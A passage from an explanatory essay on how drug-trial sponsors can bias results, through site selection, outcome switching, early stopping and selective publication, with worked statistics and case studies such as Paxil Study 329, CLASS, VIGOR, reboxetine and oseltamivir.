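A sponsor can also select patients indirectly, through its choice of sites. The clearest evidence comes from outside medicine. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) cites the economist Hunt Allcott's analysis of 111 randomised trials of an American energy-saving programme, which covered more than eight million people. The company behind the programme began at sites where the programme had a large effect. Results from the first ten sites considerably overstated the effect at the next 101, even though every site assigned the programme at random.

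Di Tillio and colleagues built a model to find out how much damage this kind of choice does. An experimental paper by Degan, Li and Xie (2019), also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, gives a simplified version. Suppose there are two cities of equal size, and a treatment has an effect of either 1 or 0 in each, with equal probability. The company privately learns the effect in one city. If the treatment works there, the company runs its trial in that city, and otherwise it runs the trial in the other. The regulator sees the result but cares about the average effect across both cities.

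| How the company picks the city | Chance of a good result | Expected average effect after a good result | Expected average effect after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| With private information | 75% | 0.67 | 0 |

A company with private information gets a bad result only if the treatment fails in both cities. A regulator who knows this can correct for it by reading a good result as 0.67 instead of 0.75, and a bad one as 0.

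Whether the correction is enough depends on how large an effect the regulator requires. Suppose the regulator's gain from approving a treatment is its average effect minus a threshold, such as the effect of an existing treatment that patients would give up. If the threshold is 0.4, the regulator's expected gain rises from 0.175 to 0.2 when the company selects the city, because the regulator no longer rejects treatments that work in only one of the two. At a threshold of 0.6, it falls from 0.075 to 0.05. At 0.7, a good result no longer justifies approval, so the trial is worthless to both sides. A regulator who didn't suspect selection would approve anyway and lose 0.025 on average.

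Degan and colleagues tested the model on volunteers playing for money. Those in the company's role made the predicted choice 84% of the time. Those in the regulator's role corrected for selection much less than they should have. When the cost was 0.7, they should have stopped approving treatments after good results once they knew selection was possible, but approvals fell only from 51% to 46%. Only 18 people played the regulator's role against human opponents, but another 18 who faced a computer that always selected made similar mistakes.

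In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) consider a researcher who sees *k* results and shows only the best. Each result is the true effect plus random noise. If the noise in a single result is at most *x* with probability *F*(*x*), the noise in the best of *k* results is at most *x* with probability *F*(*x*)ᵏ. A reader who knows *k* can subtract the average inflation, so how much the reader learns depends on how widely the best result varies.

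With normally distributed noise, the best of two results has a variance only 68% as large as that of a single random result, so the selected result is more informative if the reader corrects for the selection. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the variance is 25% larger and the selected result is less informative. With Gumbel noise, selecting the best of *k* results raises the result by a fixed amount (the logarithm of *k*) and leaves its spread unchanged.

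All of this requires the reader to know *k*, the number of results the researcher chose from. Di Tillio and colleagues show that substantial uncertainty about *k* tends to harm the reader. As *k* grows, a reader who doesn't suspect any selection ends up approving almost everything, and so might as well not have seen the trial.

Unlike showing the best of *k*, removing everyone below a cutoff makes the remaining results less informative when the noise is normal, even if the reader knows the cutoff. A run-in that removes people who do badly is closer to using a cutoff, although readers can recover some of the missing information if the report states how many people left.

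### How long and how large

Short trials miss harms that take time to develop. In the tacrine trial, 42% of patients who took the drug had at least one abnormal liver test, and the abnormality peaked an average of ten weeks after first use. The randomised phase lasted six weeks, and a new trial of that length in people who had never taken tacrine would have ended before the typical peak. Short trials cost less, lose fewer patients and limit time on a placebo, but a six-week trial provides little evidence about the long-term safety of a drug that people will take for years.

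Small trials miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000 and a trial gives it to 300 people, there is a 74% chance that no case will occur. To have a 95% chance of at least one case, the investigators would have to treat about 3,000 people. Even then, one case would not show that the drug was responsible.

Harm is harder to detect when it is a common illness, because some people in the control group will have the illness too. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack during the trial from 1% to 2%. With 500 patients in each group, the trial has only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so the company could usually report "no significant difference" in heart attacks truthfully. It would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the harm. Sponsors normally choose a trial's size to detect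 the drug's benefit, which may need far fewer patients. Readers can check the confidence interval, which would show that the trial had not ruled out a doubling of the risk.

Stopping a trial early because the drug seems to work can exaggerate its benefit. Suppose a drug's true advantage is 5 points, the estimate halfway through the trial has a standard error of 2.5, and a committee will stop the trial if that estimate exceeds 7.5. About 16% of such trials will stop early, and they will report an average advantage of 8.8 points, because only trials with lucky results exceed the threshold. The halfway estimates from the trials that continue will average slightly below 5, so readers who gave every trial equal attention would get an accurate average.

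Committees stop trials early for a good reason, to avoid leaving half the patients on a worse treatment. Stopping early exaggerates the benefit only slightly when a trial has already recorded many outcomes, because luck then has less influence. PARADIGM-HF stopped early, after a median follow-up of 27 months, but by then about 2,000 patients had died of cardiovascular causes or gone into hospital with heart failure. Early stopping is therefore unlikely to have made its estimate of the benefit far too high, though it did cut short the randomised comparison of long-term harms.

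## Choosing outcomes, time points and analyses

Investigators usually measure many things in a trial, on several dates, and can analyse the results in more than one way. The protocol names one or two primary outcomes, the measurements that will decide whether the treatment worked. When the protocol is written, a sponsor can help its drug by picking an outcome on which the drug should do well. This changes the question the trial answers, as a weak comparator does, but the answer may still be correct. If the sponsor picks the outcome, date or group of patients that looks best after seeing the data, the answer becomes unreliable, because results that look good by chance are the most likely to be picked.

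### Outcomes chosen before the trial

A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as a cholesterol level, that stands in for something patients care about, such as survival. Surrogates often change within weeks, whereas a trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and several years. If each unit of change in the surrogate changes the real outcome by an amount *b*, then

$$\text{effect on outcome}=b\times\text{effect on surrogate}+\text{effect by other routes}$$

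A trial that measures only a surrogate doesn't show how the drug affects the outcome the surrogate stands in for. The drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial suppressed irregular heartbeats, the surrogate, but increased deaths. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, the supposedly protective kind, by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. But in a trial of about 15,000 people that Pfizer paid for, deaths were 58% higher among those who took the drug. Pfizer stopped developing it in 2006.

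A composite outcome counts patients who have any one of several events. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group. Twenty patients die in each group, and another 100 in the control group and 70 in the drug group are admitted to hospital. The drug has reduced "death or hospital admission" by a quarter, from 120 patients to 90, without reducing the number of deaths. Investigators have good reasons to use composites, since more events make a real effect easier to detect, and a patient who dies early cannot be admitted to hospital later. But readers also need the figures for each event.

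Rating scales raise a similar problem because they add up different symptoms. The 17-item Hamilton scale for depression gives up to 6 points for poor sleep, so a sedating drug can lower the score without improving mood. Another problem arises when trials report the share of patients whose score halves. A patient who goes from 24 to 12 counts as a success, while one who goes from 24 to 13 counts as a failure, so a small average difference between groups can appear as a much larger difference in the number of successes.

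The number of side effects in a report depends on how staff ask about them. Patients mention more problems when a nurse reads out a checklist than when she asks how they have been. If the nurse asks everyone the same general question, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the trial will record fewer harms and be less likely to detect a difference. Staff then sort patients' complaints under standard terms. A vague term can hide a serious event, and dividing one common problem among several narrow terms can make it look rare.

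### The arithmetic of many outcomes

Suppose a useless drug has ten independent outcomes, and the investigators call a difference significant at the usual 5% level. Each outcome has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, so the chance of at least one significant result is

$$1-0.95^{10}=0.40$$

or 40%. Half of these false positives will favour the drug and half the comparator. The chance of at least one in the drug's favour is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%.

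Real outcomes are rarely independent. For example, a patient who recovers from depression will improve on most depression scales. The table shows how the chances change if every pair of outcomes has the same correlation and the measurements are normally distributed.

| Correlation between outcomes | At least one significant result | At least one in the drug's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 22% |
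| 0.5 | 29% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |

Every row has the same average number of false positives, 0.5 per trial. When outcomes are correlated, a trial is less likely to have any false positives, but a trial that has one is more likely to have others. Several significant results on similar scales are therefore weaker evidence than the same number on unrelated scales.

A single outcome can also yield twelve results if it is tested at two time points, in three subgroups and with two ways of counting patients. Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. But readers can apply it only if they know how many tests were run, just as readers in Di Tillio and colleagues' model need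 to know how many results the researcher chose from.

### Protocols and publications compared

Outcome switching means reporting a different main outcome from the one fixed in advance. To find out how common it is, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, compared the protocols of 102 trials approved by two Danish ethics committees in 1994 and 1995 with the 122 articles that came out of them. The trials had 3,736 outcomes, with a median of 27 per trial.

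Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in either the protocol or an article, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the two. Researchers demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials, left one out in 20, promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12, and introduced a primary outcome that the protocol did not mention in 11. Some trials had more than one kind of change. The researchers did not acknowledge a change in any of the articles.

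Significant results were also more likely to be reported in full. The odds that an article gave enough data on an outcome for a meta-analysis were 2.4 times as high for significant outcomes as for others. Among measures of harm, the odds ratio was 4.7. A ratio of 2.4 would mean, for example, full data for 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. When Chan and colleagues asked the trials' authors whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 who replied said no, but the protocols showed that all 42 had done so. The few authors who later gave reasons most often cited a lack of significance, clinical importance or space.

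These figures do not show that sponsors were to blame. Industry alone had funded 61% of the trials with major discrepancies and 49% of the other trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The preference for significant results also did not vary detectably with funding source. In *Outcome reporting bias in randomized trials*, Chan, Krleža-Jerić and colleagues (2004) compared protocols with published reports for trials funded by the Canadian government and found changed primary outcomes in 40% of them.

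Among the Danish trials, changes to primary outcomes favoured significant results in 16 and nonsignificant results in 14. The rest were mixed or unclear. A nonsignificant result can suit a sponsor, for instance if the outcome is a side effect, and some changes may only have clarified a vague protocol. Researchers clearly changed outcomes often and without telling readers, but the Danish evidence is much less clear about whom the changes helped.

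Internal company documents give stronger evidence of the direction of bias. Gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, became a huge commercial success through off-label use, meaning use for conditions it was not licensed to treat. The number of Americans taking it rose from about 430,000 in 1996 to nearly 6 million in 2001 (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010, *Reporting bias in medical research*). Lawsuits over its marketing then forced the release of protocols and research reports. Vedula and colleagues (2009) used these documents to study 20 trials of the drug in conditions such as migraine, bipolar disorder and pain (*Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use*).

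The companies had published 12 of the 20 trials. In 8 of the 12, the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the protocol. The protocols for the published trials listed 21 primary outcomes. The articles omitted 6 of these and reported 4 as secondary outcomes. The articles listed 28 primary outcomes, of which 12 were new. When a trial had failed on its planned primary outcome, the company either did not report the trial in full or reported it with a different primary outcome. Five of the eight published trials that claimed a significant benefit had a changed primary outcome.

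Untidy protocols alone do not easily explain this pattern. But the evidence covers only one drug, and the documents came from litigation in which one of the researchers, Kay Dickersin, had written an expert report.

### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran Study 329 to test the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 people aged 12 to 18 with major depression. The trial randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. The protocol named two primary outcomes (the change in the Hamilton score and the proportion of patients who responded) and six secondary outcomes. The planners wanted enough patients to detect a 4-point difference on the Hamilton scale, which they considered clinically meaningful.

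Martin Keller and his co-authors published the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*. Paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on either primary outcome (*P* = 0.11 for response and 0.13 for the change in score), but they concluded that it was "generally well tolerated and effective". They relied on four other outcomes that were significant but were not in the protocol: a Hamilton score of 8 or less, a doctor's rating of overall improvement, and ratings of depressed mood on two scales.

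An independent team (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, using the original protocol, the company's full report and patients' individual records. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (*P* = 0.20), and neither drug showed a significant benefit on any planned outcome. A rough calculation from the team's confidence intervals puts paroxetine's advantage over placebo between −0.7 and 3.9 points. The trial therefore did not rule out a modest benefit, but it made the 4-point benefit in the protocol unlikely.

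Le Noury and colleagues also found that the company's report had tested 28 outcomes. If a drug had no effect and the 28 outcomes were independent, there would be a 51% chance of at least one significant result in the drug's favour, and the average number of such results would be less than one. Four significant results is more than that average, but the outcomes overlapped heavily, and two of the four measured almost the same thing. The protocol also required a test for any difference among the three groups before each drug was compared with placebo, but the article reported only the comparisons with placebo.

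Much of the dispute is about when the four outcomes were added to the study. The company's report refers to an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. The 2015 team asked GSK for this plan several times but never received it. Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* that the academic authors, not the company, had added the outcomes before the unblinding. They wrote that they had done so because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young patients.

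Even if that account is right and nobody picked the four outcomes because of their results, the article's conclusion would not be justified, since the planned outcomes had failed and the authors had not corrected for the number of tests. Keller and colleagues answer that they had reported the failed primary outcomes openly, that most results favoured paroxetine, and that the drug was already known to work in adults. Those points would have supported calling the results promising, but not calling the drug effective in adolescents.

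The 2015 team and Keller's group also disagreed about the drug's harms. In *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2015), John Nardo, one of the 2015 team, said that the original article had included suicidal thoughts under "emotional lability", which made them appear less common. His team reported clinically significant increases in suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine. Keller's group objected that the team had known which drug each patient took when it reclassified the events, and had examined detailed records for only 93 patients, 85 of whom had withdrawn from the trial.

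Keller's group also cited an FDA analysis in which the increase in suicidal events in Study 329 was not significant. But the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.42 to 33.21, so the true risk on paroxetine could plausibly have been anywhere from less than half to 33 times the risk on placebo. The same analysis found that antidepressants of paroxetine's type roughly doubled the risk across all the trials in young people (relative risk 1.96, interval 1.28 to 2.98). Study 329 was too small to settle the question alone, and its data were too weak to support the claim that paroxetine was "well tolerated".

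Both sides had interests at stake. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one member of their team, David Healy, had been an expert witness against GSK over paroxetine, and that lawyers suing GSK over Study 329 had paid another member to analyse the company's documents. Healy describes a proposal in a company document to publish the favourable parts of Study 329 for commercial reasons, although the trial had not shown that the drug worked. GSK has said that the 2001 article reflected its authors' honest views and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. Its authors also deny that it was ghostwritten. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle American charges over several drugs, including the unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and an allegation that it had helped to prepare a misleading article about the trial.

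The journal took no action for more than two decades. On 8 September 2025 a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. Three weeks later the journal attached an expression of concern to the article and announced a review. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) quotes the *BMJ* editor Peter Doshi's complaint that the notice did not specify the concerns.

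A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd lacked standing, without ruling on whether the article was accurate. Murgatroyd was then still waiting for the outcome of the journal's review, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). He has since filed a second suit. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* describes it as an attempt to make Elsevier attach a corrective notice before it sells access to the article.

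### Six months of the CLASS trial

The argument over the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) was about when to stop counting outcomes rather than, as in Study 329, which ones to report. Pharmacia hoped to show that its COX-2 inhibitor celecoxib (Celebrex) caused fewer serious stomach problems than older arthritis drugs. It planned two trials, one against ibuprofen and the other against diclofenac, and both ran for a year or more. The main outcome was ulcer complications, such as bleeding or perforation.

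In September 2000 the medical journal *JAMA* published an article that combined the two trials and gave results for the first six months. Eleven patients on celecoxib had ulcer complications, compared with 20 on the older drugs (annual rates of 0.76% and 1.45%), but the difference was not significant (*P* = 0.09). The difference was significant for a composite outcome that also included ulcers with symptoms but no complications (2.08% against 3.54%, *P* = 0.02). Complications alone also differed significantly among patients who were not taking aspirin (0.44% against 1.27%, *P* = 0.04), but hardly differed among those who were.

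The article did not mention that the company already had results for a longer period. Those results became public in 2001, when the FDA released its review for an advisory meeting. Michael Wolfe, a doctor who had co-written a favourable editorial in *JAMA*, learned of them only because he sat on the advisory committee. In *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (2002), Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe compared the article with the protocols and the full data. Over the whole period, the groups had similar numbers of ulcer complications, and almost all the complications in the second half were in patients taking celecoxib.

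The trial's investigators replied that the later data were misleading. They argued that more patients had stopped taking diclofenac than celecoxib because of stomach symptoms, and that these patients were probably the most likely to develop ulcers. After six months, the trial would therefore be comparing ordinary patients on celecoxib with unusually resistant patients on diclofenac. This is a reasonable concern, but the protocols had not set six months as the cut-off, and readers could not judge the argument because they did not know there were later data.

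In 2002 the FDA kept the standard warning about stomach bleeding on celecoxib's label and added that CLASS had found no significant difference in complicated ulcers. PRECISION, a Pfizer-funded trial of about 24,000 patients that reported in 2016, found fewer serious gastrointestinal events on moderate doses of celecoxib than on ibuprofen or naproxen. All patients in that trial also took a drug to protect the stomach. The six-month article may therefore have been right that celecoxib is easier on the stomach, but its evidence was much weaker than it appeared.

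### Heart attacks and deaths on rofecoxib

The VIGOR trial assigned about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or rofecoxib (Vioxx), Merck's rival COX-2 inhibitor. In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that rofecoxib had halved the rate of serious gastrointestinal events. The article also reported more heart attacks on rofecoxib (0.4% of patients, against 0.1% on naproxen). It attributed most of the difference to the 4% of patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin, and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart.

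The published percentages were based on 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks before the trial ended. Counting them brings the totals to 20 and 4 and raises the ratio from 4.25 to 5. All three were in the large group of patients who did not need aspirin, where the article had reported no significant difference between the drugs. Leaving them out did more to support the article's explanation than to change the overall ratio.

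The journal's editors published an expression of concern in December 2005, after documents from lawsuits showed that at least two of the authors had known of the three heart attacks well before publication. The authors replied that the heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance, and that including them would not have changed the conclusions. But the cut-off for stomach events, on which rofecoxib did better, was about a month later than the one for cardiovascular events. The editors stood by their concern, saying that the two dates had inevitably skewed the results and that neither they nor the academic authors had known the dates differed.

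Fixing a cut-off date in advance normally protects against selective reporting, because nobody can then move it to exclude an unwelcome event. Here the plan itself allowed more time for a benefit to appear than for a harm. Naproxen's possible protective effect also made the result hard to interpret, because a trial comparing two active drugs cannot show which one changed the risk. In September 2004 Merck withdrew rofecoxib after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

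Merck had other placebo-controlled evidence much earlier, from two trials testing whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. McGauran and colleagues report that both published articles listed the deaths without a statistical test and described the drug as "well tolerated". In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (2008), Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal examined the articles alongside company documents from the lawsuits. They found that Merck had pooled the two trials in April 2001 and counted 34 deaths on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo, in groups of just over 1,000 patients each. The death rate on rofecoxib was about three times that on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77).

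That analysis counted each death in the group to which the patient had been randomly assigned, even if the patient had stopped taking the tablets. The figures Merck sent to the FDA a few months later came from an "on-treatment" analysis, which leaves out deaths that occur more than a short time after a patient stops. This can be useful for harms that disappear soon after the last dose, because it excludes events the drug is unlikely to have caused. But it can also conceal a harm, because people made ill by a drug may stop taking it and die a month later, and the analysis will not count their deaths. Psaty and Kronmal concluded that Merck's approach had made the risk of death look smaller than it was.

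Merck denied hiding the deaths, saying that it had kept the FDA informed and that the causes of death showed no pattern that pointed to rofecoxib. Varied causes make it less likely that one biological effect explains the excess deaths, but they don't make an excess of this size likely to be chance. Psaty and Kronmal had both worked as consultants for people suing Merck, but Merck itself had calculated that the death rate tripled.

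## Leaving trials and results unpublished

A sponsor can mislead readers by publishing only the trials that came out well, even if it faithfully reports each published trial's planned outcomes. This is called publication bias.

### How selection inflates an average

Suppose a drug's true advantage over a placebo is 0.20 standard deviations, which is a small benefit. The company runs many trials of about 180 patients, so each trial's estimate has a standard error of 0.15. An estimate significantly favours the drug if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.15, or 0.294. If the company publishes only the trials that significantly favour the drug, every published estimate will exceed 0.294, although the true advantage is 0.20.

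With normally distributed estimates, a true effect θ and a standard error σ, the average published estimate is

$$\theta+\sigma\,\frac{\phi(k)}{1-\Phi(k)},\qquad k=\frac{1.96\,\sigma-\theta}{\sigma}$$

Here φ(*k*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *k*, and 1 − Φ(*k*) is the area under the curve to the right of *k*, which is the share of trials the company publishes. In the example, *k* is 0.63, the height is 0.328 and the area is 0.265. The published average is therefore 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.328/0.265, or about 0.39, nearly twice the true effect.

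| True effect | Standard error | Share of trials published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 27% | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 2.5% | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.075 | 76% | 0.23 |

Under this rule, a useless drug would look almost as good as one that works. The two would differ mainly in the number of hidden trials, which readers don't know. Combining more of the published trials in a meta-analysis would not help, because it would only estimate 0.39 more precisely. Larger trials do help, because having four times as many patients halves the standard error and lowers the published average to 0.23.

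Real companies do publish some disappointing trials. To measure how much selective publication actually inflates the published findings, researchers need a list of trials compiled without regard to their results.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

The FDA has such a list. A company must register with it every trial that it intends to use in support of a new drug, including the planned analysis, and must later submit the results of that analysis with the raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with the journals for 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. (Erick Turner had once reviewed drugs for the FDA.)

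The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. The companies had left 22 of these unpublished, published 11 as positive, and published only 3 in line with the FDA's judgement. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The journal figure was therefore about a third higher, and for individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. By the FDA's analysis, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Roughly, then, leaving trials out raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way articles reported the remaining trials raised it to 0.41. The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA covered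 trials that had failed on their planned primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a favourable result.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. The researchers may have overcounted the unpublished trials, because they ignored articles that covered several trials. They considered whether some trials had been too flawed to publish, but thought this a poor excuse for well-funded companies whose protocols followed international guidelines.

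In an update also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs, on a slightly revised count. Journals inflated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the researchers found no hidden or misreported trials.

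Six of the other eight negative trials were unpublished, and five of those six tested vilazodone. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article. It reported a significant benefit, but used a different method from the one planned for handling patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials' results under the planned method, the benefit was 0.10 and not significant.

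Part of the fall in inflation may come from larger trials, because hiding failures inflates an average less when trials are large, as the table above shows. The median trial of the newer drugs had about 440 patients, compared with 148 for the older ones. But trial size can't explain why companies reported more of their failures as failures. Turner and colleagues give much of the credit to new registration and reporting rules, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought improvement anyway. Their evidence covers only the benefits of one class of drug.

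Other drug classes have had similar problems. Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, traced the trials behind the new drugs, from many specialties, that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. According to *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a commentary on their study, a quarter of the trials were unpublished, and most of those were unfavourable.

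### One trial in several articles

Sponsors can also distort the record by publishing a trial only as part of an article that pools several. In *Evidence b(i)ased medicine* (2003), Melander, Ahlqvist-Rastad and colleagues at the Swedish drug regulator examined 42 placebo-controlled trials of five antidepressants, all selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class that includes Prozac. Of the 21 trials that found a significant benefit, 19 had an article to themselves, compared with only 6 of the 21 that did not. Most of the rest appeared only in pooled articles, and four were never published.

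Twenty-one trials contributed to at least two publications each, and three of these contributed to five. For one drug, companies published three pooled analyses of the same trials, with different first authors and no references to one another, so a reader could easily have taken them for independent evidence.

But the average results hardly changed when Melander and colleagues included the duplicates that readers could not have recognised. A larger bias came from the choice of analysis. Nearly all the reports to the regulator gave both an analysis of everyone randomised and an analysis of only the patients who had followed the protocol. Only two of the stand-alone articles gave both. The others tended to give the analysis of patients who had followed the protocol, which was usually more favourable.

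Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 patients respond to a drug and 35 of 100 to a placebo, an advantage of 5 percentage points. Thirty patients leave the drug group, many because of side effects, and ten leave the placebo group, none of them having responded. If the article leaves out these patients, the response rates become 40 of 70 (57%) and 35 of 90 (39%), and the advantage grows to 18 points. For two of the five real drugs, the published articles drew on every trial and still exaggerated the benefit considerably, so selective reporting must have been the cause.

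### Reboxetine

The missing trials of the antidepressant reboxetine changed the conclusion as well as the size of the effect. Britain, Germany and other European countries had approved the drug from 1997, but the United States had rejected it. When the German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) began to assess reboxetine, it asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a list of all its trials, but Pfizer did not provide a complete one. IQWiG then announced that it could not reach a verdict because it lacked data on almost two thirds of about 4,600 patients. After this became public, Pfizer handed over most of the missing reports.

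Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients, 74% of whose data had been unpublished. In the one published placebo trial that reported remission, meaning a depression score below a set threshold, 48% of patients on reboxetine reached it, compared with 27% on placebo. In the six unpublished trials, the figures were 42% and 41%. From the published trials, reboxetine also seemed about as good as SSRIs, and no more likely than placebo to make patients stop treatment because of side effects. With all the trials included, it was worse than SSRIs, and 12% of patients stopped taking it because of side effects, compared with 6% on placebo. Eyding and colleagues called the drug ineffective and potentially harmful.

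According to PharmaTimes' *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine*, Pfizer replied that it discloses its trial results to regulators around the world. Disclosure to regulators would not have helped doctors, who depended on the journals.

European regulators then reviewed the drug and disagreed with the German verdict. *Reboxetine review of benefits and risks*, from the British medicines regulator (MHRA), describes the balance as still positive. According to Xagena's *MHRA: the balance of risks and benefits of Reboxetine remains favourable*, the European review used 11 placebo trials and put the odds of a response at 1.47 times those on placebo, a significant difference. Eyding and colleagues had calculated a ratio of 1.24 from seven trials (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.56).

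The choice of trials probably explains some of the disagreement. The German team left a small trial in hospital patients out of its average because the result was far better than the others, and excluded another favourable hospital trial because it lasted only four weeks. Reboxetine may help severely ill patients more. The German team's interval also includes a modest benefit, so the data did not justify the word "ineffective". But the only published trial in the German comparison gave an odds ratio of 2.47, far above both reviews' figures. The psychopharmacologist Phil Cowen, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to BMJ paper on the effectiveness of Reboxetine*, supported full access to trial data but warned that meta-analyses can produce different results even when all the data are available.

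### Oseltamivir

Governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug oseltamivir partly because they believed it would prevent serious complications. In *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations*, Kaiser, Wat and colleagues (2003) pooled ten company trials and found 59% fewer hospital admissions among infected patients given the drug. Eight of the ten had never appeared in full in a journal. Cochrane reviewers relied on this analysis until 2009, when Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that they had not seen the data behind it. The reviewers asked Roche for the full clinical study reports, which are far more detailed than journal articles, and received them in 2013.

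Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) published the results in *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children*. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and it caused nausea and vomiting. Patients on oseltamivir had fewer reported cases of pneumonia, but there was no such reduction in the trials that used a detailed form to diagnose it. Regulatory documents also revealed the mismatched capsule caps in one of Roche's trials.

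Roche disagreed with the review's conclusions and defended the drug. Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, then analysed individual patients' data from Roche's trials. A group that Roche had supported funded the analysis. Among patients with confirmed influenza, they found that those given the drug had symptoms for about 25 fewer hours and were less likely to go into hospital (0.6% against 1.7%).

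The two teams differed mainly over which patients to count. Jefferson's team counted everyone randomised, including people who turned out not to have influenza, because doctors often prescribe without a test and because the drug might affect the antibodies used to confirm infection. When Dobson and colleagues counted everyone, their estimate was about 18 hours, close to Jefferson's. The effect on hospital admissions is less certain, since so few patients were admitted. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023) pooled more trials in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* and found no significant reduction, even in patients with confirmed infection. The full reports therefore largely upheld the benefit for symptoms but undermined the claim about admissions, which had been the main justification for the stockpiles.

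### Missing harms

Side effects are even easier to leave out than benefits, because an article can report its main outcome in full and still have little room for them. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies of Health Care Interventions* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared published and unpublished information. In the comparisons that counted adverse events, the published versions left out between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%.

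This doesn't mean that drugs are nearly three times as dangerous as they seem, because adverse events can be missing from both the drug group and the control group, and many are minor. Golder and colleagues found that adding unpublished data usually made pooled estimates of risk more precise but seldom changed their direction or statistical significance. Even so, a rare harm may become visible only when all the cases are counted together.

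McGauran and colleagues describe a review of antidepressants for children in which the published trials suggested that the benefits of some SSRIs outweighed their risks. When unpublished trials were included, the evidence suggested that the risks could outweigh the benefits for every SSRI examined except fluoxetine. A New York lawsuit that GSK settled in 2004 alleged that the company had run at least five trials of paroxetine in young people and published only one, Study 329.

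### Sponsors, researchers and journals

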